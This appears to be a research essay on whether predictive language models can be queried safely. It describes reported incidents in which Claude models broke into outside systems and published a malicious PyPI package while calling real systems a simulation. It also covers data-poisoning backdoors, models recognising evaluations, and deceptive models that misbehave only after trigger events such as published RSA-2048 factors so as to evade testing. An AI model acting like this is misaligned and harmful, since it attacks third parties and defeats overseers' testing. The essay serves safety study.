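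The institute's researchers also tested whether models recognized the test by its task or by its simulated surroundings. They ran ordinary tasks from their own staff's coding sessions in the simulated environment and asked models to distinguish the results from the real sessions. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. Models could still identify the sabotage scenarios, which ran in the same environment. They recognized those scenarios by the unlikely task, as we would expect from the argument.

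In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) varied the realism of the scenarios directly. They showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and counted how often it mistook the test for the real one. A judge that could not tell them apart would make this mistake half the time. In tests that tempted a model to cheat on a programming task, the judge made it 4.6% of the time at first and 32.8% of the time after the testers had real system prompts, tools and code to work with.

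The same materials left the rate near zero in an improbable scenario where a model learns that it is about to be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. Making the story more detailed and plausible raised the rate to 15%, and adding the real materials then raised it to 19.3%.

People sometimes have improbable conversations, and models can mistake these for tests. When Kissane and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare pairs of real transcripts, it tended to judge those with harmful requests less realistic and ordinary coding sessions more realistic. Gemini 3 Pro had less of this bias. When they were not asked to judge realism, Sonnet 4.5 and a smaller Claude model mentioned a test in about 1% of their answers to harmful requests from real users.

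Measurements on a wider range of models also show that realism reduces suspicion. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes changes to a tool in which one model improvises a scenario to test another. On Claude models, rewriting the instructions for implausible scenarios and filtering out unrealistic moves together cut the suspicion that models voiced by a median of 47.3%. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues had a copy of the tested model criticise each move and choose the most realistic version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then mistook tests for real use 26% of the time, up from 10%, and GPT-5.5 did so 6% of the time, up from 1%. Recent models can therefore still recognise most tests when asked.

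Ahlqvist and colleagues treat what a model mentions unprompted as a lower limit on its awareness, and what it can distinguish on request as probably close to an upper limit. The gap between the two is large, and looking inside the models has not closed it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier reading the internal activity of six models scored above 0.7 on each at separating test prompts from real-use prompts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a model may represent a difference between two sets of prompts without drawing any conclusion from it.

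It is also unclear how much the suspicion changes what models do. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated as the tests became more realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that worrying behaviour was more common in more realistic scenarios for three models and less common for GPT-5.5. But those scenarios also contained subtler requests and less pressure, which may explain the differences.

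The results fit the argument, but they also fit a simpler account. Models may have been trained on many descriptions of tests that involve shutdowns and sabotage, and fine-tuning may have taught them to comment on such things, as it taught Gemini to doubt dates. This learned association would produce the same suspicion even if the models didn't weigh how improbable a scenario is. To separate the two accounts, researchers would need equally improbable scenarios that have never featured in tests.

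A reader of Google DeepMind's update gave an example closer to a manipulated hypothesis. While working in AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents use computers to carry out projects, Gemini 2.5 Pro became convinced that "a hostile, intelligent adversary" was manipulating its environment, and wrote a manifesto about it. This anecdote shows that a language model can reach such a conclusion without a researcher suggesting it, but not how common such conclusions are.

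### When models took the real internet for a simulation

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents from 2026 in which Claude models made the opposite mistake, with worse consequences. Each took place during a security exercise whose prompt said the model had no internet access. A configuration error had given it access, and the models broke into outsiders' systems.

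In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. It described real websites as part of an impressively elaborate simulated internet, and when security companies' scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

When Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident itself, the model had clearly recognised such signs after only three of its actions, or about 1%. A low figure would be natural for a Bayesian with good reason to trust the prompt, since each sign has to overcome a strong prior. But a long series of such signs should gradually have weakened that prior, and the reverse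 happened. The researchers paused the transcript at various points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The model answered yes about 88% of the time shortly after it had settled on the plan, but close to 0% of the time by the point when it published the package, more than a thousand actions later.

In another of the incidents, an internal research model tested its surroundings and concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. No observation could count against a perfect replica, just as no past data can count against simulators who reproduce them exactly. But a replica of the whole internet for one exercise should have had a tiny prior weight, whereas misconfigured networks are common. The model eventually realised that the systems were real and stopped its attack.

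In July 2026, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, partly because of an experiment in which researchers edited the evidence in the Mythos 5 transcript. At one point in the transcript, stronger signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model continued to act against outside systems in about 45% of replays either way. Its attempts to upload the package by the original route ended only when the transcript explicitly stated that the host was live on the public internet. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards continuing the task.

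The model's own earlier text seems to have been part of the cause. A reminder to stay within the scope of the exercise stopped the behavior 90% of the time when nothing followed it, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns did. This resembles the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model treats its own output as evidence.

A model's statement that it is in a simulation or a test is thus weak evidence of the probability it assigns to being in one, and the same caution applies to the measurements of stated suspicion. The incidents also suggest that a model can keep accepting a prompt's framing despite much contrary evidence. Such a model might accept even a very improbable history, such as a two-thousand-year ban on machine learning, without considering that someone forged it. That would weaken the amplification effect, but only by accident, and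 the model would also miss a real forgery.

### Planted documents in rare contexts

Experiments on planted training data involve an actual manipulator. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed a small number of documents into the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The models were meant to behave normally otherwise.

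A few hundred planted documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the planted documents were a far smaller share of their data, but the attack worked just as well. Its success depended on the number of planted documents rather than their percentage of the data. Smaller experiments with a different behaviour gave the same result, as did experiments with planted data in fine-tuning.

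Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the extra clean text. The odds formula suggests a further reason. Suppose that a training set contains N honest documents, of which h contain the phrase, and n planted documents, all of which contain it. Before the model reads the phrase, the odds that a document is planted are n/N. The phrase appears in every planted document but only in a fraction h/N of the honest ones, so the amplification factor is N/h. Multiplying the two gives

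(n / N) × (N / h) = n / h

The size of the clean dataset cancels out. If 200 planted documents contain the phrase and only two honest ones do, the odds that a document containing it is planted are 100 to 1, whether the model has seen a million other documents or a billion. The model learns a great deal about language from those other documents, but hardly anything about what follows this phrase, because nearly all the relevant data for a rare phrase are planted. For a common phrase, h grows with the dataset, and honest documents would soon outnumber a fixed number of planted ones.

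Real training follows this calculation only roughly. The smallest number of planted documents in the experiment did not produce the planted behaviour, although it would have done so in a predictor that simply counted continuations. Further training on clean text also weakened the behaviour, even though text without the phrase contains no evidence about what should follow it.

The planted documents had almost no effect on ordinary text and controlled the output when the right prompt appeared, as a manipulated hypothesis is supposed to do. But the models learned this behaviour from direct examples. They did not have to infer that an attacker existed or predict what he would write, as a predictor would have to do to produce a hidden AI's false textbook. The attacker also had to know the prompt in advance. In the experiments that taught a model to switch from English to German, similar phrases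 rarely triggered the switch, so an attacker who guessed the wording slightly wrong would usually have failed.

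## Choosing queries under an improbability limit

If a predictor responds to improbable queries as the odds formula implies, its users can use only a limited amount of improbability. With a prior weight of one in a million and an agent who is certain to match the query, the improbability limit is 20 bits, but users who accept only a 1% chance of a manipulated answer can use about 13, and those who accept 0.1% can use 10. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* treats this limited amount as a new resource. Nobody was running such queries when the post appeared, so the risk from them was close to zero. Accepting a little of that risk could be worthwhile if the queries reduced a larger one, such as running out of time before dangerous AI arrives.

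### Slowing AI in the predicted world

Several of the strategies that Hubinger and colleagues discuss use the allowed improbability to condition on events that would delay AI, such as a nuclear war, the loss of the chip factories or a steep rise in the price of computing. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* points out that the predicted researchers only have to write their solution down. A plan can therefore be excellent for a query even if it would be terrible in the real world because it ruins any chance of using the solution. However, users can copy text out of a prediction, but not a treaty or a generation of trained researchers.

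Suppose a user asks for five years of research. The predictor assigns a 1% chance that a hostile AI arises in that time and writes the answer, and a one-in-a-million chance that such an AI already exists. The user then adds to the query the news that an earthquake has destroyed the main chip factories. This event has a probability of 1 in 100 and makes a later hostile AI ten times less likely. But an AI already in control could fake the news, so the odds that one exists rise by a factor of up to 100. The table continues the example with more independent clauses of the same kind.

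| Clauses | Surprise | Chance that a later AI wrote the answer | Chance that an existing AI did | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 1% | 0.0001% | 1% |
| One | 6.6 bits | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Two | 13.3 bits | 0.01% | 1% | 1% |
| Three | 19.9 bits | 0.0005% | 50% | 50% |

The first clause cuts the total risk to about a ninth. The second returns it to its original level, and the third raises the chance of a manipulated answer to about 50%. A user who thinks only about future AIs would believe that every clause had made her safer.

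Even the first clause lowers the total risk only if an existing AI is improbable enough. At a prior weight of about one in 11,000, the clause leaves the total risk unchanged. At one in 1,000, it would raise the total risk from 1.1% to about 9%. The risk therefore can't fall below the probability of an existing AI, and every condition that the AI can fake raises the risk further. Hubinger and colleagues think this probability could be quite high by the time anyone builds a predictor this powerful, since uncertainty about what other laboratories have built might be enough to raise it.

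Users can make a condition less improbable by choosing a more likely event, such as the American ban on exporting chip designs in *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*. Such a ban is plausible because the United States has a long history of protectionist policies, and it would delay production by a few years while manufacturers built factories in the country. Users can also ask about a shorter period, which adds no condition but gives honest researchers less time, so the research has to be more modest.

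### Lowering the floor

An earlier cutoff for the training data lowers the floor directly. If it reduces the probability of an existing hostile AI from one in a million to one in a billion, it adds about 10 bits to the allowance. The cutoff itself uses none of the allowance, but the predictor has less knowledge, and the user can ask only about the years between the end of the data and the present. A cutoff before the internet, when AI was much weaker, would probably leave too little text to train on. Hubinger and colleagues suggest collecting a dataset now that is rich enough to train good models well into the future, so that later developers would lose less knowledge by using an early cutoff.

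Hubinger and colleagues also consider keeping recent data but removing everything written by an AI. They hope the predictor would learn that AIs exist but that their writing never appears in the data it observes. This adds no improbability either. However, a single AI-written text that slipped through would contradict that rule, and nobody knows how to control what a model infers about how its data was collected. Perhaps the most fatal problem, according to Hubinger and colleagues, is that a hostile AI could persuade people to write what it wants, and their text would pass the filter.

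Simulators also set a minimum weight for manipulated hypotheses, which changing the date cannot lower. An AI inside the predicted world has to exist by that date, but simulators can simulate 1990 as easily as 2050. The total weight of both kinds of manipulated hypothesis determines the limit. If an existing AI has a weight of one in a million and simulators have one in ten million, using data old enough to reduce the AI's weight to one in a billion raises the limit only from about 20 bits to about 23. Raising it much further requires lowering the weight of simulators.

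Users can stay above this floor by keeping their queries probable, but they then lose some of the control over the predicted world that made the queries useful. A predictor with a fixed physical camera would remove the floor. Hubinger and colleagues also mention a predictor that considers simulations but refuses on principle to let them affect its answers, as a person might refuse to give in to blackmail. They doubt that training could produce this in a system that only predicts, since refusing seems to require something closer to an agent.

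### Safer AIs and better questions

A user can suppose that the AIs in the predicted world are probably safe, instead of trying to exclude AIs. She might condition on all the major laboratories adopting a method she trusts, such as whole brain emulation, which copies a human brain in software. Suppose half of the AIs that might arise would otherwise be hostile, and the method would reduce this to one in ten. If the probability of adoption is 1 in 30, conditioning on it adds about 5 bits of improbability. This makes a later hostile AI five times less likely but raises the odds that one already exists by a factor of up to 30.

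This only works if the user already knows a safe method, and Hubinger and colleagues ask why she would not then build the AI that way herself. They answer that the query can also suppose things she cannot arrange, such as better coordination between laboratories. They also consider conditioning on an announcement that a vaguely described technique has worked. The announcement should raise the predictor's confidence in the technique if the predictor is uncertain about it, but is evidence of a mistake or manipulation if the predictor is certain that the technique fails. The user may not know which case applies, and Hubinger and colleagues do not think anyone yet understands alignment well enough to rely mainly on this strategy. They recommend it as a fallback in case the attempt to exclude AIs fails.

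A user could also ask the predictor how to query predictors safely. Human researchers are more likely to work this out than to solve alignment completely. If they have a 1 in 100 chance of doing the first within five years and a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing the second, asking for the first requires half as many bits of improbability. This reduces the original problem but doesn't remove it, because the answer still has to come from a predicted human rather than an AI. The predicted researchers may also report that they found no safe method, which would be a serious setback for a laboratory whose plans depended on one. Hubinger and colleagues add that research done today makes the strategy safer because it raises the probability that the predicted researchers succeed.

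*Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* proposes letting the predicted research run for five years and then asking what the researchers wish they had done instead. This supposes nothing unusual and could expose a research programme's weaknesses before anyone works on it for five years. If a predictor's data end a few years ago and its users have since learned that they chose the wrong programme, they can suppose that they chose the right one. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* recommends looking for choices that depended on random details. If the original decision was close to a coin flip, supposing that it went the other way adds only about one bit of improbability.

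### How much to ask for in one query

Some research divides into parts that people can do separately. Suppose that a plan has two independent steps with natural probabilities x₁ and x₂, and that the manipulated hypothesis has a small prior weight w. A single query for both steps has a risk of about w/(x₁x₂). Two separate queries have a combined risk of about

w/x₁ + w/x₂ = w(x₁ + x₂)/(x₁x₂)

Separate queries are therefore safer when x₁ and x₂ add up to less than one. For example, if the weight is one in a million and each of two steps has a probability of one in a thousand, asking for both at once gives a 50% chance of manipulation, while asking separately gives about 0.2%. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* used graphs to reach a similar conclusion, that separate queries are better for unlikely steps and joint queries are better for more likely ones.

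The post also found that a user who queries the predictor for one step should usually ask for the other as well. In its example, an easy step succeeds 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. If she asks only for the hard step and does the easy one herself, she has a 10% chance of failing at the easy one. Asking for both raises the odds of manipulation by only 11%, from one in 100,000 to about one in 90,000 with the same prior weight. This calculation assumes that honest answers always work and that the hard step does not need the easy step's result pasted in, because pasting in results would add more surprise.

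The simplest strategy is to make less ambitious requests. Hubinger and colleagues observe that if a model cannot produce a full solution to alignment, requesting one adds risk without benefit. They suggest writing a list of increasingly improbable conditions, measuring how much the answers improve at each step, and stopping when they no longer do. This works if the model reaches the limit of its ability before the conditions exceed the improbability limit. A stronger model's answers might keep improving past the improbability limit because the model has begun to predict a more capable but hostile author, and the user would then take the improvement as a reason to continue.

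A query that asks for less can still be quite useful. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a predictor that imitates one researcher who has slept well and is in a good mood, and they would welcome a long run of that person's best days. If one day in ten is that good, a history with ten such days in a row has an improbability of 33 bits, while each of ten separate queries for one good day has an improbability of only 3.3 bits.

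They also give an upper limit for the whole approach, roughly what a group of highly capable people could achieve in perfect conditions over about five years. If a user asks for more than that, the predictor will almost certainly attribute the work to an AI, however carefully the user words the rest of the prompt.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post from 2022, finds the same trade-off in a quantilizer, a system that returns a random choice from the best fraction q of the outputs that a trusted source would produce. If the source is a model of ordinary good people, a single sample is very unlikely to either take over the world or solve quantum chemistry. Lowering q might yield a more capable biologist, an ordinary biologist having the best insight of her life, or a hostile AI pretending to be a biologist. The post concludes that quantilizing increases a generative model's danger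 about as much as its power.

Selecting the best fraction q of a source's outputs makes any bad output at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the source. *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) applied this bound to GPT-3 and noted that q is then the probability that a person would write the prompt, which is so low that the guarantee is very weak. This is partly because every word of the prompt lowers q, including wording that no agent could have foreseen.

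### Details, wording and random choice

Supporting details such as dates, sources and corroborating reports can rule out a joke, but each adds to the query's improbability according to how surprising it would be if honest researchers did the work. If an honest textbook has a 90% chance of still being online a week later, including that detail adds only 0.15 bits. Naming the city where the researchers live could add several bits without ruling out anything that matters.

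Hubinger and colleagues assume an agent that can fake every observation, so no detail counts against it. A weaker agent might find some details harder to supply than honest researchers would. Suppose a query includes cryptographically signed endorsements of a textbook from ten named experts. A hidden AI that cannot forge the signatures would have to persuade the experts that a false textbook is correct. If it would succeed one time in ten, and a correct textbook would convince them half the time, the endorsements reduce the AI's odds by a factor of five. If the AI would persuade them more often than a correct textbook would, the endorsements raise its odds instead.

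Leaving unnecessary details out of a query makes it less improbable. Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* does this with a test meant to make a hostile AI reveal itself by offering it an opportunity to take power. In the first version, all of humanity has promised to surrender its military to any superhuman AI. In the second, only the leaders of one country have promised this, on condition that the AI helps to destroy another country. The last version says only that some opportunity exists that would harm people and benefit such an AI, and defines harm and benefit with long lists joined by "or". Each version is more probable than the one before, and the predictor fills in whatever is left out with the most likely details. Jermyn made these revisions because an AI might notice an implausible offer and refuse it, but they also help keep the query within an improbability limit.

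Some details are unavoidable, since a fake news report needs names and sentences. Choosing at random helps, unless users draw an event from a list that the agent knows. If users always paste in the same 300-word report, an agent who has read it could publish it word for word. At three bits a word, the exact text has about 900 bits of surprise under the intended hypothesis, so even a minute chance of an agent doing this would outweigh honest research. Writing a new version with randomly chosen details for every query removes that advantage. This works even if the agent knows that users are doing it, as long as they keep the finished wording secret.

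If a prompt has been published, a predictor may also continue it by reproducing the source. For example, a predictor trained on Jermyn's post may continue "The contents of the textbook are:" with the next paragraph of the post instead of a textbook.

### Measuring the limit

All these calculations use the predictor's probabilities, which may differ greatly from the user's. She needs to know the probabilities it assigns to her condition and to a manipulator already existing. If the condition is about the future, she can look up the first directly as the predictor's probability for the observation, although a manipulated hypothesis may have inflated it. Hubinger and colleagues expect that probability to be substantially harder to find if the condition describes a changed version of the present.

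The second probability is harder to obtain because the predictor gives probabilities only for observations, and a hidden AI would try to prevent any observation that revealed it. A low probability for the headline "Hidden AI discovered" could mean that such an AI is unlikely to exist or that it is unlikely to be caught. Asking the predictor to name the author of an answer has the same weakness, since an AI that forged the answer would sign a human name. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* lists as an open question whether anyone could test this prior safely.

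The odds formula suggests an indirect test. In the earlier example with the chip factories, the user adds independent clauses that each have a natural probability of 1 in 100. An ideal predictor gives the first clause a probability of 1% and, given the first, gives the second about 1%. The third gets about 2%, because by then about 1% of the probability belongs to a hypothesis under which the clause is certain. After the third clause, that hypothesis holds half of the probability, so a fourth clause gets about 50%. If unrelated and unlikely events start to look likely once the user has supposed a few others, a hypothesis that predicts the whole list now holds much of the probability. The user can see this from the probabilities without reading any text that the hypothesis would produce.

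The test cannot identify that hypothesis, which might be harmless fiction with a disastrous plot. It also requires clauses that are independent of each other and a predictor close to the ideal, which present language models are not. Hubinger and colleagues propose a cruder experiment for existing models, comparing the effects of telling them that chip production has fallen, that every AI has spontaneously melted, and that they are in ancient Greece. This could show whether predictions change gradually or abruptly as a premise becomes less likely, but it would not measure the prior weight of a manipulated hypothesis.

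Any measurement would also go out of date. Hubinger and colleagues point out that people who act on a predictor's advice may do strange things, which would lead later predictors to assign a slightly higher probability to a hidden AI. They compare this to using up a shared resource, so they prefer a few actions with broad effects to many with narrow ones.

### Whether useful work fits within the limit

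Jermyn, who is among the optimists, starts *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* by asking the predictor for the next five years of posts on an alignment forum, which needs no special condition. If hostile AI is too likely to arise within five years, users can choose a shorter period. They can then steer the research mildly towards the most important questions and run many predictions in parallel. He expects this to work well if alignment splits into many separate problems. If alignment requires a long sequence of ideas, each building on the last, users will have to condition on events that delay AI.

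*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* compares a query with simply trying the same plan in reality. Let n be the probability, before any condition, that the predicted world contains no manipulator, and c the natural probability that the plan succeeds. If an honest answer always solves the problem and a manipulated one is always fatal, the query succeeds with probability

nc / (nc + 1 − n)

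This is greater than c whenever n is greater than 1/(2 − c), which is only a little over one half for a plan that is unlikely to succeed. If a plan has one chance in 1,000 of succeeding and a manipulator has a probability of one in a million, the plan would almost certainly fail in reality, but a query that conditions on its success returns honest work 99.9% of the time.

The post also considers people whose main problem is time. They expect to solve alignment in 35 years and dangerous AI to arrive in 25, each with a standard deviation of five years. If the two dates are independent, they have about an 8% chance of solving alignment first. If a predictor's work saved them ten years, that chance would rise to 50%. Using the predictor would improve their odds even if the queries had an 80% chance of ending in disaster, because they were so likely to fail anyway.

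This reasoning can justify queries beyond the improbability limit. The post's rule is never to suppose an event whose probability is below the odds of a manipulator multiplied by the odds of success by other means. If the chance of a manipulator is one in a million and the chance of success otherwise is 10%, the lowest acceptable probability is about one in nine million, and 90% of the answers at that probability would be manipulated. The post advises staying far above this bound, since using it would take extraordinary confidence in one's forecasts. People who expect hostile AI soon have the strongest reason to take such risks, but if the predictor shares their expectation, their improbability limit is also the strictest.

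Other critics doubt that careful conditioning can compete with less restricted ways of using a model. *The Case for Predictive Models*, a 2024 defence of conditioning, acknowledges that the approach had attracted little follow-up work. In the discussion, a critic argued that if one generation of models could greatly speed up safety research when used at full ability, careful users might have to wait two more generations for the same help, and would then get it from a much more dangerous model. The defender expected the larger models to arrive anyway, and thought that ordinary training methods would also become riskier with them. Careful users would also have to rely on everyone else with access to be careful. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a member of the responsible team asking about her future great-grandchildren out of curiosity and receiving a manipulated answer.

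The most basic objection is that these predictions are safe only where hostile AI was already unlikely. Suppose that thirty years of research would solve alignment and that a hostile AI has a 1% chance of arising in any year. People who do the research themselves have a 26% chance of meeting such an AI before they finish. If they instead ask the predictor for thirty separate one-year pieces of research, the chance that at least one piece comes from a hostile AI is also 26%, so they save time but do not reduce this risk.

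Adding the chip-factory clause to each query lowers the chance of a later AI to 0.1% per query and raises the chance of an existing one to 0.01%, for a total of about 3% across all thirty queries. Well-chosen conditions can therefore make the predicted world safer than the real one, which answers the objection for work that can be split up this way. But if the predictor puts the chance that a hostile AI already exists at one in 1,000 instead of one in a million, the same thirty queries have about a 94% chance of returning at least one manipulated answer.

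## Whether staying on-distribution is a workable safeguard

A user who cannot estimate the improbability limit could try to stay within it by asking only ordinary questions. Machine learning researchers call an input on-distribution when it comes from the same probability distribution as the training data, and most of their guarantees cover only such inputs. The term is also used more loosely for inputs that merely look familiar and for inputs to which the predictor assigns high probability. The user's protection depends on which of these properties her question has.

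### What makes a question ordinary

An invented news report that researchers have solved alignment can have the same vocabulary, grammar and layout as real reports, so a filter that measures resemblance to the training data would let it through. But the predictor may still give the reported event a probability of one in a billion, and the amplification factor depends on that probability, not on the style.

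Developers get inputs from the same process as the training data by holding back a random part of the documents they collected. The exact text of a held-back document is extremely improbable, but Ville's inequality still applies, so these documents will rarely favour a manipulated hypothesis by much. Users' prompts do not come from this process, however realistic they are.

The upper bound on the probability of a manipulated answer is useful only if the predictor itself assigns the condition a high probability. The exact wording of any long text is improbable, so in practice the user should check the probability of the claims that an agent might want to bring about.

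| Input | Looks like training data | Comes from the same process | Predictor finds its claims likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document held back at random | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| An invented report of rain in London | Yes | No | Yes |
| An invented report that alignment is solved | Yes | No | No |
| A real report that someone picked because it was astonishing | Yes | No, because of the selection | No |

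### Guarantees for ordinary data

In 1978, Solomonoff proved that a predictor using his prior makes only a limited total error on data that really arrive. For a sequence of zeros and ones, the bound is

Σ E[(P − Q)²] ≤ K × (ln 2)/2 ≈ 0.35 K

Here P is the predictor's probability that the next bit is 1, Q is the probability under the intended hypothesis, and K is the length of that hypothesis in bits. E averages over the data that the intended hypothesis would produce, and the sum runs over the whole sequence. If K is 1,000, the sum is at most 347. Each time P differs from Q by at least 0.5, the sum grows by at least 0.25, so the predictor makes fewer than 1,400 such errors on average, even in an endless sequence. The bound holds without removing any manipulated hypotheses from the mixture.

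The guarantee is much weaker for a system that always follows the single most probable hypothesis. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, note that the error bound for such a system grows with the inverse of the true hypothesis's prior weight, while the bound for a full Bayesian mixture grows only with the logarithm of that inverse. For a prior weight of one in a million, these factors are a million and about 20 (using base-2 logarithms).

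Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limit harm by staying close to a source that people already trust. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the exact rule. Outputs that score above the threshold for the best fraction q have their original probability multiplied by 1/q, and outputs below it get zero probability. Outputs at the threshold share the remaining probability in proportion to their original probabilities. If the trusted source would cause some kind of harm one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 1/100 would cause it at most one time in 10,000. This limit holds even if nobody knows in advance which outputs are harmful.

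*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is very likely safe, but a determined search for the best apple might end with a bad one. If the rotten apple looks the best, someone who takes the best-looking apple always gets it, while someone who picks at random from the hundred best-looking apples gets it one time in 100.

These results support asking ordinary questions. A Bayesian predictor rarely stays wrong for long on real data, and small departures from a trusted source increase risk only slightly. But Solomonoff's bound limits the total error across all predictions, so it doesn't rule out a large error on a particular one, and the quantilizer's bound gives little assurance if the source itself is unsafe.

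### Averages and rare inputs

Suppose a model's average loss is 0.001 bits above the ideal. Its loss could still be 100 bits above the ideal on one input in 100,000 if it were perfect on all the others. An excess of 10 bits means the model gave the correct continuation about a thousandth of the probability it should have, so an excess of 100 bits is a complete failure. Similarly, 1,400 large errors are negligible in a trillion forecasts, but a manipulator may need only one, and Solomonoff's theorem does not restrict when the errors occur.

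Testing on held-back data has a similar gap, as the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains. If a model gives a harmful answer to one input in ten million, a test on a million inputs has about a 10% chance of finding one. A billion uses would produce about 100 harmful answers, even if users' inputs came from the same distribution as the test inputs.

The Alignment Research Center adds that a model usually spends more time in use than in training. A deceptive model could therefore misbehave at random, rarely enough to pass its tests but often enough to succeed eventually. Similarly, a hypothesis inside a Bayesian predictor could assign one ten-millionth of its probability to a false forecast at every step and lose only about 0.14 bits of weight over a million observations.

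A bound on average error also treats a rise in probability from 1% to 2% the same as a rise from one in a billion to 1%, because both add about one percentage point. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda point out that the second should worry us much more. People already take care to make the most devastating events extremely rare, so an event that is very unlikely when humans are in control may be far worse than one that happens now and then.

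### Deviation without amplification

A manipulated hypothesis can also change the forecast on an ordinary question. It keeps its weight by agreeing with the intended hypothesis on all past data, then gives a different forecast once. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how small the prior penalty on such a hypothesis is.

Adding an instruction to any model of how trusted people act can produce an altered model that behaves identically until some event has happened and then pursues a different goal. If the instruction takes 20 extra bits, the altered model starts with at least about a millionth of the original's weight. The two models give identical forecasts until the event, so data from before it cannot change the ratio of their weights.

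More training data rules out instructions that refer to events in the data, but others always remain. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets. An unprecedented event may be new in some simple respect without looking strange to a user.

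On ordinary questions, the harm from a manipulated hypothesis depends on its prior weight. These questions don't amplify that weight, so a hypothesis with a weight of one in a million changes any probability by at most about one in a million, and a randomly drawn answer comes from it about one time in a million. If manipulated hypotheses are that rare, asking only ordinary questions is a fairly good safeguard, at least until people ask many millions of them.

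Staying on-distribution doesn't work if the manipulated hypotheses already outweigh the intended one, as in Wei Dai's calculation. The improbability limit is then below zero bits, and even a question with no added condition gets a manipulated answer most of the time. The oracle in Matolcsi's story is in this position. It notes that its memory contains no visible interventions by simulators, but it does not conclude that there will be none later. The question about the president is ordinary, and the oracle still gives the answer the simulators want.

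If a system follows only its most probable hypothesis, a slight difference in weight between a manipulated hypothesis and the intended one determines whether the manipulated one has complete control over the outcome or no influence on it. Many predictors also stop learning once people start to use them, so from then on a hypothesis can deviate on every question without losing any weight.

### Staying close to a learned predictor

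*Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution is supposed to come from. For a fine-tuned language model, the usual choice is the original predictor, and a KL penalty or limit keeps the new model close to it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that staying close to the predictor does not keep the model close to the people the predictor learned to predict. In a new situation, a predictor must assign some probability to simple behaviour it cannot rule out, even if no person would behave that way. Training that rewards such behaviour can then select it with only a small increase in divergence.

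They tested this with the language model Mixtral, which played both a teacher and a student in a conversation. Reinforcement learning rewarded the teacher when the student's replies had a positive tone. The total divergence from the original model over a whole conversation could not exceed 10 nats (about 14 bits) in some runs and 20 nats (about 29 bits) in others. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward.

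The trained teachers learned to say nothing, because the student then often said nothing either. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty messages, since more silence was the natural continuation after those. Ten nats correspond to a probability of about one in 22,000, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the original model above the trained one in 85% of pairs at the lower limit and 89% at the higher.

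The experiment involved no manipulated hypothesis, and according to the paper, the systems were too weak to test the whole theory. But the experiment shows that a modest limit on divergence can permit behaviour that would look very odd in the training data. An ordinary prompt is therefore not a sufficient safeguard if later training has searched for high-scoring answers.

### Signals that testing is over

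In an instruction to behave well until some event occurs, the event can be anything that happens in use but not in training. Dates are the simplest example. A dataset that ends in 2025 contains no real news from 2026, but users in 2026 will paste such news into their prompts. Testers can put a later date on a prompt, but they cannot supply news of events that have not happened yet.

A cryptographic puzzle makes an even more reliable signal. RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge, is the product of two secret primes. Anyone can check a proposed pair of factors with one multiplication, but finding the pair is extremely hard. A model trained before anyone publishes the factors could behave well until they appear in its input, then misbehave. Testers who do not know the factors cannot trigger the misbehaviour on purpose, and a random guess at one of them has less than one chance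 in 10³⁰⁰ of being right.

The Alignment Research Center describes a trigger based on a puzzle that a deceptive AI expects people to solve eventually. Apart from the solution, the prompt can be routine. For example, a published factorisation might appear in the news and later in textbooks, so users would soon include it in ordinary questions.

The same factors can also cause amplification if the predictor gives almost no probability to anyone having found them.

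### Finnveden's argument about unlimited data

Lukas Finnveden's *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* considers what would happen if the data never ran out. Evan Hubinger defined a training objective as outer aligned at optimum if every model that performs optimally on it is aligned with our goals. He argued that prediction objectives do not meet this definition, because optimal prediction is Bayesian inference on a universal prior like Solomonoff's, and that prior is probably open to manipulation.

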